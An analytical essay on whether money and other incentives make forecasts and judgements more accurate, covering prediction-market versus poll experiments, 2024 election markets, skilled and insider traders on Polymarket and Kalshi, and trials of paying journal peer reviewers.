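In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared a scoring-rule market with a double auction in the third season of the tournament. They randomly assigned about 1,300 people to one or the other and scored both markets on 147 questions. The scoring-rule market was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against the double auction's 0.245, a statistically significant difference. The double auction did worst on questions with few traders and early in a question's life. Both markets used play money and paid participants the same flat fee, so the improvement came from the trading rules.

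This may explain why polls beat the market in the earlier experiments, which used double auctions. In the fourth season, the researchers compared team polls with a scoring-rule market instead, and the two were statistically tied. They also ran separate versions for "superforecasters", the project's name for people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table gives the average Brier score on 136 questions and the number of forecasters in each group.

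| System | Other forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring-rule market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll with full formula | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Choosing elite forecasters lowered the score by about 21% (lower is better), while using a poll instead of a market made no significant difference. A simple average of the forecasts from two elite teams, with at most 28 people in total, scored about 0.176, which was better than the weighted forecasts of the 430 people in the ordinary poll.

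The elite poll's small lead over the elite market is particularly hard to interpret because the researchers did not assign the elite forecasters at random. Those who had been elite for longer chose which system to join, and most new members stayed with a system similar to their old one. The poll formula also extremized the forecasts, while the market did not. When the researchers extremized the elite market's prices by the same amount, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156.

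Selection seems to explain the elite groups' large advantage, though perhaps not all of it. Elite forecasters had more practice, and some may have tried harder because they knew the project had singled them out and because it paid for them to attend workshops.

Earnings are a rather noisy guide for a market organiser trying to identify skilled forecasters, even when everyone starts with the same amount of play money, because one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's earnings for the season. Among forecasters below the elite level, Brier-score rankings in polls were more consistent from one season to the next (a correlation of 0.38) than earnings rankings in markets (0.20). Earnings were a better guide to skill among the very top traders, who, when they moved to a poll, were about as accurate as newly elite forecasters who had qualified through polls.

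### Betting on whether experiments will replicate

Scientists have also traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. The traders had no betting odds to copy, and they usually completed a survey first, so researchers could compare market prices with the same people's survey answers.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber and colleagues ran markets on whether 44 psychology findings would replicate, using money they gave the traders. They counted a forecast as correct if it was above 50% for a finding that replicated or below 50% for one that did not. Among the replications completed in time for the analysis, the final prices were correct for 71% and the survey averages for 58%.

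Later projects found a smaller difference between markets and surveys. Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (2018), and 13 replicated. The correlation with the results was 0.84 for market prices and 0.76 for survey averages. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four projects. Market prices were correct for 73% of them, and the correlation with the results was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the surveys.

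The markets did only slightly better than a simple average of the survey answers, even though traders could spend more time on the questions and learn from each other's trades after completing the survey. This suggests that most of the useful information was already in the survey answers. The average may have come so close because these answers, unlike the geopolitical forecasts, did not go out of date while the market was open.

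### Which channels the comparisons isolate

Each of these designs holds some of the four channels (effort, honest reporting, selection and weighting) constant and lets others vary.

| Comparison | Held constant | Could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Real and play money on matched events | Events | Traders, effort, honesty, weighting |
| Karlsruhe payment schemes | Selection, average pay | Effort, risk-taking, weighting |
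| Random assignment to a market or a poll | Selection, flat pay | Weighting, teamwork, effort |
| Traders' prices and stated beliefs | People, information, flat pay | Weighting, way of answering |
| Elite and other forecasters | Questions, system | Selection, practice, status |
| Replication markets and surveys | People, findings | Effort, honesty, weighting, learning from other traders |

The effect of weighting is the easiest to isolate. Dana and colleagues lowered the score from 0.283 to 0.217 by changing only how much each stated belief counted, without any forecaster trying harder or being more honest. That improvement was almost four times as large as the final difference between the combined beliefs and the market price. A market weights its traders automatically, while a poll's organiser needs past results to weight forecasters well. An organiser without them may therefore have more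 reason to use a market.

We can learn much less about honesty from these comparisons. Most people have little reason to lie about a football match or a foreign election, so there was little dishonesty for money to correct. Managers may have reason to lie about whether their own projects will finish on time, so a company can't assume that an unpaid poll of them would do as well.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to trade on the same questions with either their own money or play money. Such an experiment would show whether a personal stake makes a given group of traders more accurate. Real-money markets may also be more accurate partly because people who refuse to risk their own money stay out, but the experiment would not measure this effect because it would leave those people out of both groups.

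## The record of large real-money markets

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on large stakes comes from the exchanges' records. On Polymarket, monthly trading grew from $3.3 million in December 2023 to $1.98 billion in December 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Researchers can use these records to measure how accurate the prices were and to see whose trades moved them, but not to learn what the same traders would have predicted with no money at stake.

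Most of the evidence comes from three exchanges. Kalshi operates under US financial regulation and first listed election contracts in October 2024. Polymarket takes deposits in cryptocurrency and lets traders stake almost any amount. PredictIt caps each trader at $850 per contract.

### The 2024 US elections

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, prices favoured the right outcome in 93% of the markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. This is the reverse of the order we would expect if larger stakes made prices more accurate.

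But the exchanges offered different questions. Kalshi and especially Polymarket ran many niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Among markets on similar kinds of events, those with more trading were no more accurate.

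A Kalshi spokesman, Jack Such, objected that the researchers should have measured calibration, by which Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" in his view (DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*). He had a point that the percentage of correct predictions doesn't measure calibration. If an exchange prices 100 contracts at 67 cents and 67 of them pay out, it is perfectly calibrated but right only 67% of the time. But calibration alone is a low standard, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

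Clinton replied that the paper's main point was how similar contracts moved, not how accurate they were. Daily price changes for the same presidential outcome were largely unrelated across exchanges. On Polymarket, prices in 58% of the national presidential markets tended to reverse the previous day's move. The prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract should add up to $1, but on 62 of the last 65 days they did not. Fees may explain some of these gaps, since nobody profits from buying both contracts for 99 cents if the fees come to 2 cents. Fees less easily explain the unrelated daily changes, which Clinton attributes to traders reacting to each other instead of to political news.

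*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses data that Kalshi supplied to compare market prices with forecasts from poll-based statistical models. Crane and Strumpf scored each forecaster every day during roughly the last month of the campaign. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Contests | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
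|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Seven battleground states | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | – |

The markets' lead over the models in the national race comes from a single outcome. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models gave him 50% or 51%. When Trump won, a steady forecast of 59.5% scored 0.164 and a forecast of 50% scored 0.25. If Harris had won, the scores would have been 0.354 and 0.25, and the models would have led by a slightly wider margin. The seven battleground states, all won by Trump, add less evidence than seven independent races would, because their results tend to move together.

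The Senate races are a better test, and the exchanges and FiveThirtyEight were almost equally accurate on them. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate. Kalshi had opened those contracts only six days before the election, and traders spent $236,000 on them, compared with $10.1 million on the Senate races. Crane and Strumpf suggest that so little money gave traders too little reason to do research, but they accept that the sample is too small to rule out chance. Clinton and Huang's finding that heavier trading did not improve accuracy also counts against Crane and Strumpf's explanation.

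PredictIt finished first in one study and last among the exchanges in the other, with a Brier score of 0.219 in the national race. These results are compatible because PredictIt's average price for Trump, 53%, counts as a correct prediction just as 59.5% does, but gets a worse Brier score for being less confident.

### How calibration varies by subject

Kalshi's defence depends on whether its prices really are well calibrated. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before a contract closed, Le estimated how the odds implied by prices compared with how often events happened. Leaving aside a constant that allows for a general lean towards "yes" or "no", the relationship is

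true odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵇ

where p is the price in dollars. If b is 1, the prices are well calibrated. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50%. The extremizing formula that improved traders' stated beliefs in the forecasting tournament was the same correction with b set at 2.

For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before closing, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33 to 1, and raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives 4.7 to 1, so events priced at 70 cents happened about 83% of the time. Weather contracts had the opposite problem in the last hour before closing, when b was 0.69 and a price of 70 cents meant a chance of about 64%.

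Sports accounted for two-thirds of Kalshi's trades, and sports prices were close to calibrated over the last two days. Such could therefore be right about the exchange as a whole, even though anyone who read a political price as a probability would be misled. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

Larger trades did not take place at more accurate prices. In political trades on Kalshi, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts. Le found no reliable difference of this kind on Polymarket and does not claim to know what causes it on Kalshi. Millions of trades can depend on the result of one election, so the data contain far fewer independent tests than trades. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise.

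### Comparisons with professional forecasters

Markets on economic statistics can be compared with professional forecasters. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 paper in which Diercks, Katz and Wright found that Kalshi's markets predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as the consensus of Bloomberg's survey of economists. The Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank market had a similar record two decades earlier. In both cases, traders could look up professional economists' forecasts before trading.

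Forecasts made without trading have sometimes been more accurate than market prices. Polymarket's chief executive has called prediction markets "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". *Testing Polymarket's 'Most Accurate' Claim*, a study described by Advisor Perspectives (2026), found that teams of superforecasters had better Brier scores than Polymarket's prices. The study compares forecasters selected for their earlier results with a market open to almost anyone.

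The markets have most clearly outperformed professionals in forecasting company profits. In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts that paid $1 if a company's earnings per share exceeded the average forecast of stock analysts. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines the first 299. One day before the announcement, the price favoured the right outcome in 77% of cases, while the analysts' latest forecasts were on the right side of the original average in 62%. Gómez-Cram's newspaper article, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, gives the market's figure as 78%.

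However, 74% of the companies beat the analysts' average forecast, so always predicting "beat" would have been right just as often. The market was right on about nine more contracts than this rule, a difference that could easily be luck. A week before the announcements, the market was right only 68% of the time, less often than the rule.

Analysts may do badly here because they have reasons to give low forecasts. Gómez-Cram and colleagues note that analysts want good relations with company managers, who like to announce that they have beaten expectations. Traders have no such reason to forecast low, so some of the market's advantage may come from honest reporting.

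The prices did contain some information beyond this known bias. The gap between actual earnings and the analysts' forecast explained 3.6% of the variation in companies' share price changes when they announced their earnings. The gap between actual earnings and the market's forecast explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%. The average contract attracted only about $23,000 of trading, so even small markets can add something to professional forecasts.

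### Who makes the prices accurate

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung used Polymarket's full transaction history to find out which traders were responsible for its accuracy. Their 2026 working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy*, covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) describes their method in detail in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, but argues for a different measure.

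A list of the most profitable accounts would include many that were lucky, so the researchers used a sign-randomisation test. They kept the market, size, price and timing of every trade an account had made, but decided at random for each event whether the account had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and classed the account as skilled if its real profit was higher than at least 95% of the simulated profits.

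For example, an account might make ten equal bets at even odds. Someone who chose sides by coin toss would win nine or more about 1% of the time and eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so nine wins would pass the test and eight would narrowly fail. A single huge win on a long shot would also fail, because about half of the coin-toss simulations would take the same side.

| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of total gains |
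|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners and market makers | 3% | Over 30% |
| Lucky winners | 29% | 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61% | None |
| Unskilled losers | 6% | None |

Market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, are only 0.1% of accounts. The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. According to The Jerusalem Post, these accounts were usually the first to react to new information, and prices were closer to the final outcome when they and the market makers did more of the trading.

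The 3% figure is weak evidence of skill on its own, because up to 5% of accounts could pass such a test by luck. Repeated success is better evidence. The researchers divided the events at random into two sets and classified the accounts separately in each. Of the accounts that passed in the first set, 44% also passed in the second, far more than luck would produce. The equivalent figure for mutual-fund managers is about 10%. Unlike the accounts that passed, about 60% of the lucky winners lost money in a separate set of events.

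The researchers did not divide the events by date, so the 44% figure does not measure how many skilled traders would still be skilled a year later. It may also overstate skill if events in the two sets were related. A trader who backed Republicans in every contest in 2024 could have done well in both sets because of a single correct guess.

Nechepurenko also points out that skill may mean different things in different markets. A skilled account could belong to someone who reads basketball injury news quickly, a weather modeller or a government official with confidential information. Sports and politics each make up about 36% of Polymarket's trading volume and cryptocurrency makes up 19%, but the published figures for skilled accounts are not broken down by category. We therefore can't assume that 3% of accounts are skilled in political markets.

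Crane and Strumpf found a similar concentration on Kalshi in 2024, where accounts with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume. The side these traders took was unrelated to how their home areas voted. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns. Critics had argued that Kalshi's prices would be biased because its traders were unrepresentative: 86% were male and half were under 30. The findings support the older marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a few active and unbiased traders set the price even if most participants bet on the candidate they like.

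PredictIt's cap on stakes makes it harder for such traders to dominate. In its 2016 presidential market, Trump contracts made up 58% of the shares bought by registered Republicans and 36% of those bought by registered Democrats. This suggests that traders' political preferences affect prices more when stakes are limited, although PredictIt may also have attracted more partisan traders.

### What the losing majority contributes

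Gomez-Cram argues that the markets' accuracy comes from a well-informed minority and not from the wisdom of crowds. But that minority is 3% of 1.72 million accounts, or about 54,000, which is a large crowd by the standards of most forecasting research. The finding is better described as evidence about how markets weight traders' judgements, because these accounts have a disproportionately large influence on prices.

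The other 97% are also necessary. Gomez-Cram writes that their losses "fund the informed minority", which gives skilled traders a reason to do research, as the theory of informed trading predicts.

This system rewards knowledge rather inefficiently, since more than two-thirds of all gains went to accounts whose success the researchers could not distinguish from luck. Trading a lot does not guarantee success either. Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost about $140. In this group, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% made a profit of more than $1,000.

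### Trading on secret information

Some traders know the answer through their jobs. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, in the first federal case of insider trading on a prediction market. They allege that he helped plan the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and that he made 13 trades on Polymarket in the week before it. His profit was about $410,000.

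Insider trading can make a price more accurate before the news is public. However, ordinary traders who expect to face insiders may stop trading, which removes the reward for honest research. A bet on a secret military operation can also warn the operation's targets, and a trader with power over the outcome could make a forecast come true. Disputes over how a contract should settle are a separate problem.

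Nobody knows how common insider trading is. Mitts and Ofir (2026), whose work Nechepurenko summarises, looked for accounts that made unusually large, profitable and well-timed bets, and estimated that these accounts made $143 million in suspicious profits. In one case, six new accounts bought contracts for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million from an October 2024 strike between Iran and Israel.

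The sign-randomisation test can't identify someone who makes a single informed bet, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule for suspected insiders. They flagged accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event and nothing else, made a profit of at least $1,000, and then stopped trading. The 1,950 accounts they flagged had a median profit of $2,758.

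The suspects' trades predicted outcomes very well, partly because the rule includes only accounts that made money. New customers who came for one event and won would also qualify as suspects, as would people who open a new account for each bet to protect their privacy. The suspects' trading volume did not significantly reduce pricing errors, so these data provide little support for the argument that insider trading is worth tolerating because it makes prices more accurate.

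Nechepurenko's measure instead estimates how much information reached the price early. It divides the change in price before the news became public by the total change from opening to settlement. If a contract opens at 10 cents, reaches 55 cents just before the news and settles at $1, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, so half of the movement came before the news. This score does not prove that anyone leaked a secret, because good research can move prices too. The measure is also hard to apply, as only one of 18 markets on the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran had suitable data. That market's score was 0.11.

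### Manipulation and fake volume

A rich trader can move a market price without any special knowledge. In autumn 2024, a French trader known as Théo used four Polymarket accounts to bet about $42 million on a Republican win. At one point he held more than 20% of the contracts that would pay if Trump won. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that the bets were meant to manipulate the price, but withdrew the suggestion after the trader's identity and motive became known.

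Théo won his bets, but a single election can't show whether he was well informed or overconfident. During the last month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap his purchases caused. If they caused all of it, one person moved the price on the largest exchange, but only slightly.

In theory, attempts at manipulation can even improve accuracy. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites earlier research in which traders who pushed prices away from the truth made markets more accurate, because informed traders were drawn in by the chance to profit from correcting the prices. This works only if somebody notices the error and thinks it is worth correcting.

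In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi tested how quickly such corrections happen. They made trades that moved prices in a random direction in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money platform, and then tracked the prices. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Traders have less reason to correct a wrong price when they can win only play money, so the experiment may overstate how long manipulation would last on a busy real-money exchange such as Polymarket. The results are more relevant to small markets, where correcting an error might earn only a few dollars.

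Publicity increases the reward for manipulating prices. Kalshi agreed in December 2025 to supply its prices to CNN and CNBC. Good Authority describes a scenario by the political scientist Andy Hall in which the price of a US presidential candidate's contracts surges. In the scenario, a newspaper reports that traders backed by a foreign government's fund are buying the contracts to win him favourable coverage, his party says the price is justified, and nobody can quickly tell what is true. Hall advises journalists to consider how much money is behind a price before they report it.

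Wash trading makes that advice harder to follow. In a wash trade, the same person or group is both buyer and seller, so the exchange records a sale although nobody has taken on new risk. Traders may do this to qualify for promotional rewards based on trading activity. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another and estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. A market that seems busy enough to resist manipulation may therefore have much less real money behind its price than its volume suggests.

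## Trials of paying peer reviewers

Prediction market prices can be checked against whether the event happened, but there is rarely a comparable test of a peer reviewer's judgement. A journal editor usually asks two or three experts to read a submitted scientific paper. These reviewers look for mistakes in the methods and reasoning, suggest changes, and recommend that the editor accept the paper, reject it or ask for a revision. Most journals don't pay reviewers for this work.

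### What the trials can measure

A reviewer's recommendation combines several judgements. One is whether the data support the conclusion, which has a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. Reviewers also consider whether the result is interesting enough for the journal, and that is partly a matter of taste. Other scientists eventually repeat a few of the experiments, and journals retract some papers, but this can take years. An editor may never learn whether a rejected paper was sound.

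Researchers who study payment measure how many invited reviewers send a report, how long they take and how highly editors rate the report, all of which a journal can record straight away. The ratings come closest to measuring accuracy, but editors don't know the truth about the paper either, so a review that misses a statistical mistake can still get full marks if the editor misses it too.

Good experiments are also hard to run. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) points out that journals must randomise submissions and obtain consent, and that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

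### Payment for speed

In an experiment published in 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor randomly assigned 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The control group had six weeks to submit a report and a second group had four. A third group also had four weeks and earned $100 for meeting the deadline. The researchers told the fourth group that the journal would publicly post how long each reviewer took.

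The shorter deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36, although referees faced no penalty for missing it. The $100 reward cut another 8 days. Public posting cut only two or three days overall, but it had a larger effect on tenured professors, who responded less than other referees to deadlines and cash. After the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than others with a four-week deadline, which gave no sign that the money had crowded out their willingness to help.

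Chetty and his co-authors found little or no effect on the quality of the reports, which they judged partly by whether the editor followed the referee's recommendation. This measures agreement with the editor, so a referee could also do well by guessing what the editor wants. Still, it is plausible that faster reviews were no worse, since a review that takes a day to write may arrive after six weeks because the referee was slow to start it.

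Earlier evidence also suggests that payment saves time. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* cites a study by Thompson and colleagues in which the median time to a first response was 90 days without payments and 70 days with them. Without payments, 16% of responses took more than six months, compared with 1% with payments. Thompson and colleagues could not compare the quality of the reports.

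### Payment for a completed review

The main benefit of paying reviewers in these schemes was faster reports. The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 for completing a review, however long it took. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) divided the period from September 2023 to March 2024 into two-week blocks. During alternate blocks, every invitation to review a research paper included the offer, while during the others reviewers received the standard letter, which did not mention money.

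| Outcome | No offer | $250 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 301 | 414 |
| Invitations accepted | 47.8% | 52.7% |
| Invitations leading to a review | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| Invitations leading to a review within two weeks | About 32% | About 42% |
| Median time to complete a review | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality rating, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

The two-week figures come from *A second test of paid peer review* (2025), a post on the blog NeuroDojo that draws on the full paper. The main result was a rise in completed reviews from 42.2% to 49.8% of invitations. This was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. The difference in how many reviewers accepted could be due to chance. Among those who accepted, 94% of reviewers offered payment and 88% of the others sent a report, so part of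 the increase may have come from more reviewers following through after they accepted.

Alternating blocks are also a weaker design than randomizing each invitation separately. The six-month trial had only about a dozen two-week blocks, and a large conference during one of them could affect every reviewer invited in that block. The 715 invitations therefore provide less information than 715 separate random assignments would.

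Cotton and colleagues found no difference in quality, but they had a limited chance of finding one. Editors rated only 205 of the 333 reports. If they rated the same share in each group, about 127 of the rated reports came from reviewers who were offered payment and 78 from reviewers who were not. With those numbers, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Pay improved performance by only about 0.2 standard deviations in the pooled reasoning experiments, and the trial had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small.

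The missing ratings could also hide a difference. According to NeuroDojo, the journal seems only to have encouraged editors to rate reports, and many didn't. If the money attracted some hasty reviewers, but editors set those reports aside without rating them, the remaining ratings would look the same as before. The median could also stay at 75 if payment produced more excellent reports and more poor ones. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract by the same team, reports a wider spread of ratings with the offer, which could be due to this or to chance. The middle half of the ratings ran from 66 to 90 with the offer and from 70 to 85 without it.

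The extra reviews were expensive because the journal also paid people who would have reviewed for nothing. It owed $51,500 for the 206 reviews completed under the offer. At the unpaid rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, so each additional one cost roughly $1,600. The researchers estimated that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. Cotton told Chagas (2025) in *Peer review in the spotlight* that the benefits were probably too small to justify the cost at most journals, but that payment might make sense in a pandemic.

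### Payment for a review that editors approve

*Biology Open*, a journal run by the non-profit publisher The Company of Biologists, pays a similar sum but attaches more conditions. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025), written by the journal's editor-in-chief and a colleague, describes the first trial. From July to December 2024, every manuscript assigned to either of two academic editors, out of the journal's ten, went to reviewers the journal had recruited in advance.

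*A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), published by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial with 80 paid reviewers for only 20 manuscripts. Freelance reviewers earned £220 per manuscript. Others received a retainer of £600 a quarter and had to review up to three manuscripts each quarter. The retainer paid partly for availability, since a reviewer who received only one manuscript still got £600. All reviewers had to submit their reviews within four working days.

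Authors received a first decision after an average of 4.6 working days, and *Biology Open 2024*, the journal's annual editorial, gives a range of two to seven. *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers*, Slashdot's summary of reporting in *Nature*, gives the usual average as 38.

The journal made paid review the default in spring 2025. The table shows the later results reported in Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

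| Outcome | Conventional review | Paid, contracted review |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| Invitations with no reply | 39% | 13% |
| Accepted invitations leading to a review | 87% | 98% |
| Average time to first decision | 37.7 working days | 5.5 working days |
| Manuscripts eventually accepted | 61% | 59% |

Multiplying the acceptance and completion rates shows that about 66% of paid invitations led to a review, compared with 20% of conventional ones, a gap of 46 percentage points. At *Critical Care Medicine*, the gap was less than 8 points, although its $250 payment was worth nearly as much as £220. The journals cover different fields, but money alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

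Recruitment probably explains much of the result in The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*. The scheme asks applicants for a PhD and, ideally, at least five more years of research experience. They must agree to answer invitations within one working day and to meet the four-day deadline. Scientists too busy to do this are unlikely to apply, so the journal sends its paid invitations to people who have already said they want the work. The results of Chetty et al. suggest that the short deadline would have helped even without pay.

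The manuscripts under paid and unpaid review also differed. In *Biology Open 2025*, an editorial on the following year, Gorelick (2026) explains that some papers stayed on unpaid review because no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. Papers that the publisher's other journals had rejected and transferred to the journal also stayed on unpaid review. Finding reviewers for a paper on an unusual subject may take longer, whether or not the journal pays them.

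*Biology Open* also tries to pay for quality. In an interview with Wilson (2026) for *ECR Asks*, Gorelick said that the journal grades every review, withholds payment for poor ones and does not rehire the reviewers who wrote them. This gives reviewers a stronger reason to work carefully than the $250 offer, which depended only on completing the review. *Research Information* reports that editors gave fewer low scores to paid reviews than to conventional ones.

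Editors who rate a contracted review know that a low grade could cost a colleague £220, which might make them more generous. Reviewers also have an incentive to write what editors like. If an editor values long lists of comments, a reviewer may get a better grade for raising ten small points than for explaining one fatal flaw.

The journal's overall acceptance rate stayed between 33% and 35% from 2023 to 2025, which Gorelick argues shows that it did not compromise on rigour. But reviewers can become less accurate without changing the acceptance rate. Suppose a journal sends 100 papers for review and 60 of them are sound. Careful reviewers might approve 54 sound papers and 6 unsound ones. Reviewers who approved 60% of papers at random would produce the same acceptance rate, but with about 36 sound papers and 24 unsound ones.

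Gorelick told Wilson that he would ideally test applicants by having them all review the same unpublished manuscript and comparing their reports with a "gold standard" review. This could help the journal choose reviewers by skill instead of years of experience. But if the gold standard is only another expert's opinion, the test would favour applicants who share that expert's blind spots.

### A game in which the reviewer's evidence is known

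*Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* (Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment with 136 students at the University of Brescia, using an adapted version of a standard trust game. In a laboratory, researchers can know exactly what a reviewer saw before giving a rating.

Two players, whom the researchers compare to an editor and an author, each start with 10 units of money. The editor can invest any amount with the author. The experimenter triples the investment, and the author decides how much to return. If the editor invests all 10 units, the author receives 30 and can either return 20, which leaves both players with 20, or keep everything.

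In most versions, a third player acted as reviewer. The reviewer saw how much an author had received and returned in an earlier round and rated that behaviour as negative, neutral or positive. The next editor saw the rating before deciding how much to invest. A useful reviewer therefore helped editors find trustworthy authors and gave authors a reason to behave well.

Squazzoni and colleagues compared four ways of paying the reviewer with a version that had no reviewer. They regrouped the players after each of the 30 rounds.

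| Reviewer's pay | Average investment, out of 10 | Share of the author's money returned |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 3.22 | 9% |
| Nothing | 5.07 | 24% |
| Fixed 10 units | 3.61 | 17% |
| Same as the editor's earnings | 5.21 | 23% |
| Same as the author's earnings | 4.50 | 19% |

Fixed pay produced the worst results of any version with a reviewer. Reviewers on fixed pay and those who earned the same as the author gave positive ratings to authors who had returned, on average, a quarter of their money or less. The other reviewers were stricter, and the authors they rated positively had returned about a third. Squazzoni and colleagues suggest that material rewards crowded out reviewers' sense of duty.

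The most relevant result for journals is the difference between fixed pay and pay linked to the editor's earnings. Fixed pay rewards a reviewer for submitting any rating, while a share of the editor's earnings rewards the reviewer for a useful one. Linked pay did about as well overall as no pay, but better in the first half of the game and worse in the second. Journals can't easily copy it because a paper's scientific value may become clear only after many years.

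In the game, as in peer review, someone else relied on the rating and nobody punished careless reviewers. Players also switched roles, as scientists do when they review some papers and submit others. But the task was much easier than reviewing a real paper. A student needed no expertise to see that an author who received 15 units and returned 2 had behaved selfishly. The experiment mainly measured how strict reviewers chose to be, whereas real reviewers can miss a mistake even when they want to find it.

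The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the tests treated the students as independent. Each version had only one group of 27 or 28 students, who played with one another repeatedly, so a few generous or selfish players could have influenced everyone else. The fixed payment was worth just 25 euro cents a round, so we can infer little from it about how a professor would respond to £220. The *Critical Care Medicine* trial paid real reviewers a flat sum and found no fall in quality, though a small one could have gone undetected.

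### Payment for finding errors

A reviewer can prove that a paper contains certain errors, even though its overall merit may be debatable. For example, a table might add up to 104%, or the published computer code might produce a different result from the one in the text. An editor can also insert known errors into a paper and count how many reviewers notice.

In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested 607 unpaid reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* by planting nine major errors in each of three papers. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors on the first paper, and training made little difference. Some reviewers may have stopped after finding enough problems to reject the paper, so the average could understate how many errors they were able to find. Even so, a report can look complete to an editor while omitting most of the major errors.

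None of the payment trials at journals used planted errors. A researcher could offer half the reviewers a flat fee and the other half a bonus for each planted error they found, with a deduction for false alarms. But if the bonus helped only as much as pay did in the reasoning experiments, the researcher would need almost 800 reviewers to detect the effect reliably. *Critical Care Medicine* received only 333 reports in its trial.

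A few schemes pay people to find real errors in published work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person to report each mistake in his books. Many recipients have kept his cheques as souvenirs instead of cashing them, which suggests that they were not mainly motivated by the money.

In 2024, the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern launched a scheme called ERROR. It pays reviewers to examine influential papers and their data and code, with a bonus that depends on how serious the errors they find are. This is much closer to an accuracy bonus than a payment for meeting a deadline. But all the reviewers can earn the bonus, so the scheme can't show how many errors they would have found for a flat fee. ERROR also relies on authors agreeing to take part, so it is likely to miss many of the scientists who have the most reason to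 fear an inspection.

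## Reputation, rankings and accountability

A journal that can't afford $250 for every review can still hold its reviewers accountable by showing their names to authors, publishing their reports or refusing papers from people who neglect their reviewing. Employers and forecasting sites apply similar pressure when they rank people by accuracy or ask them to justify their predictions.

Damage to a reputation depends on the audience, whereas a $20 fine is the same whoever is watching. A careless report does no harm to a referee's reputation if nobody reads it, and very little if its readers can't tell that it is wrong.

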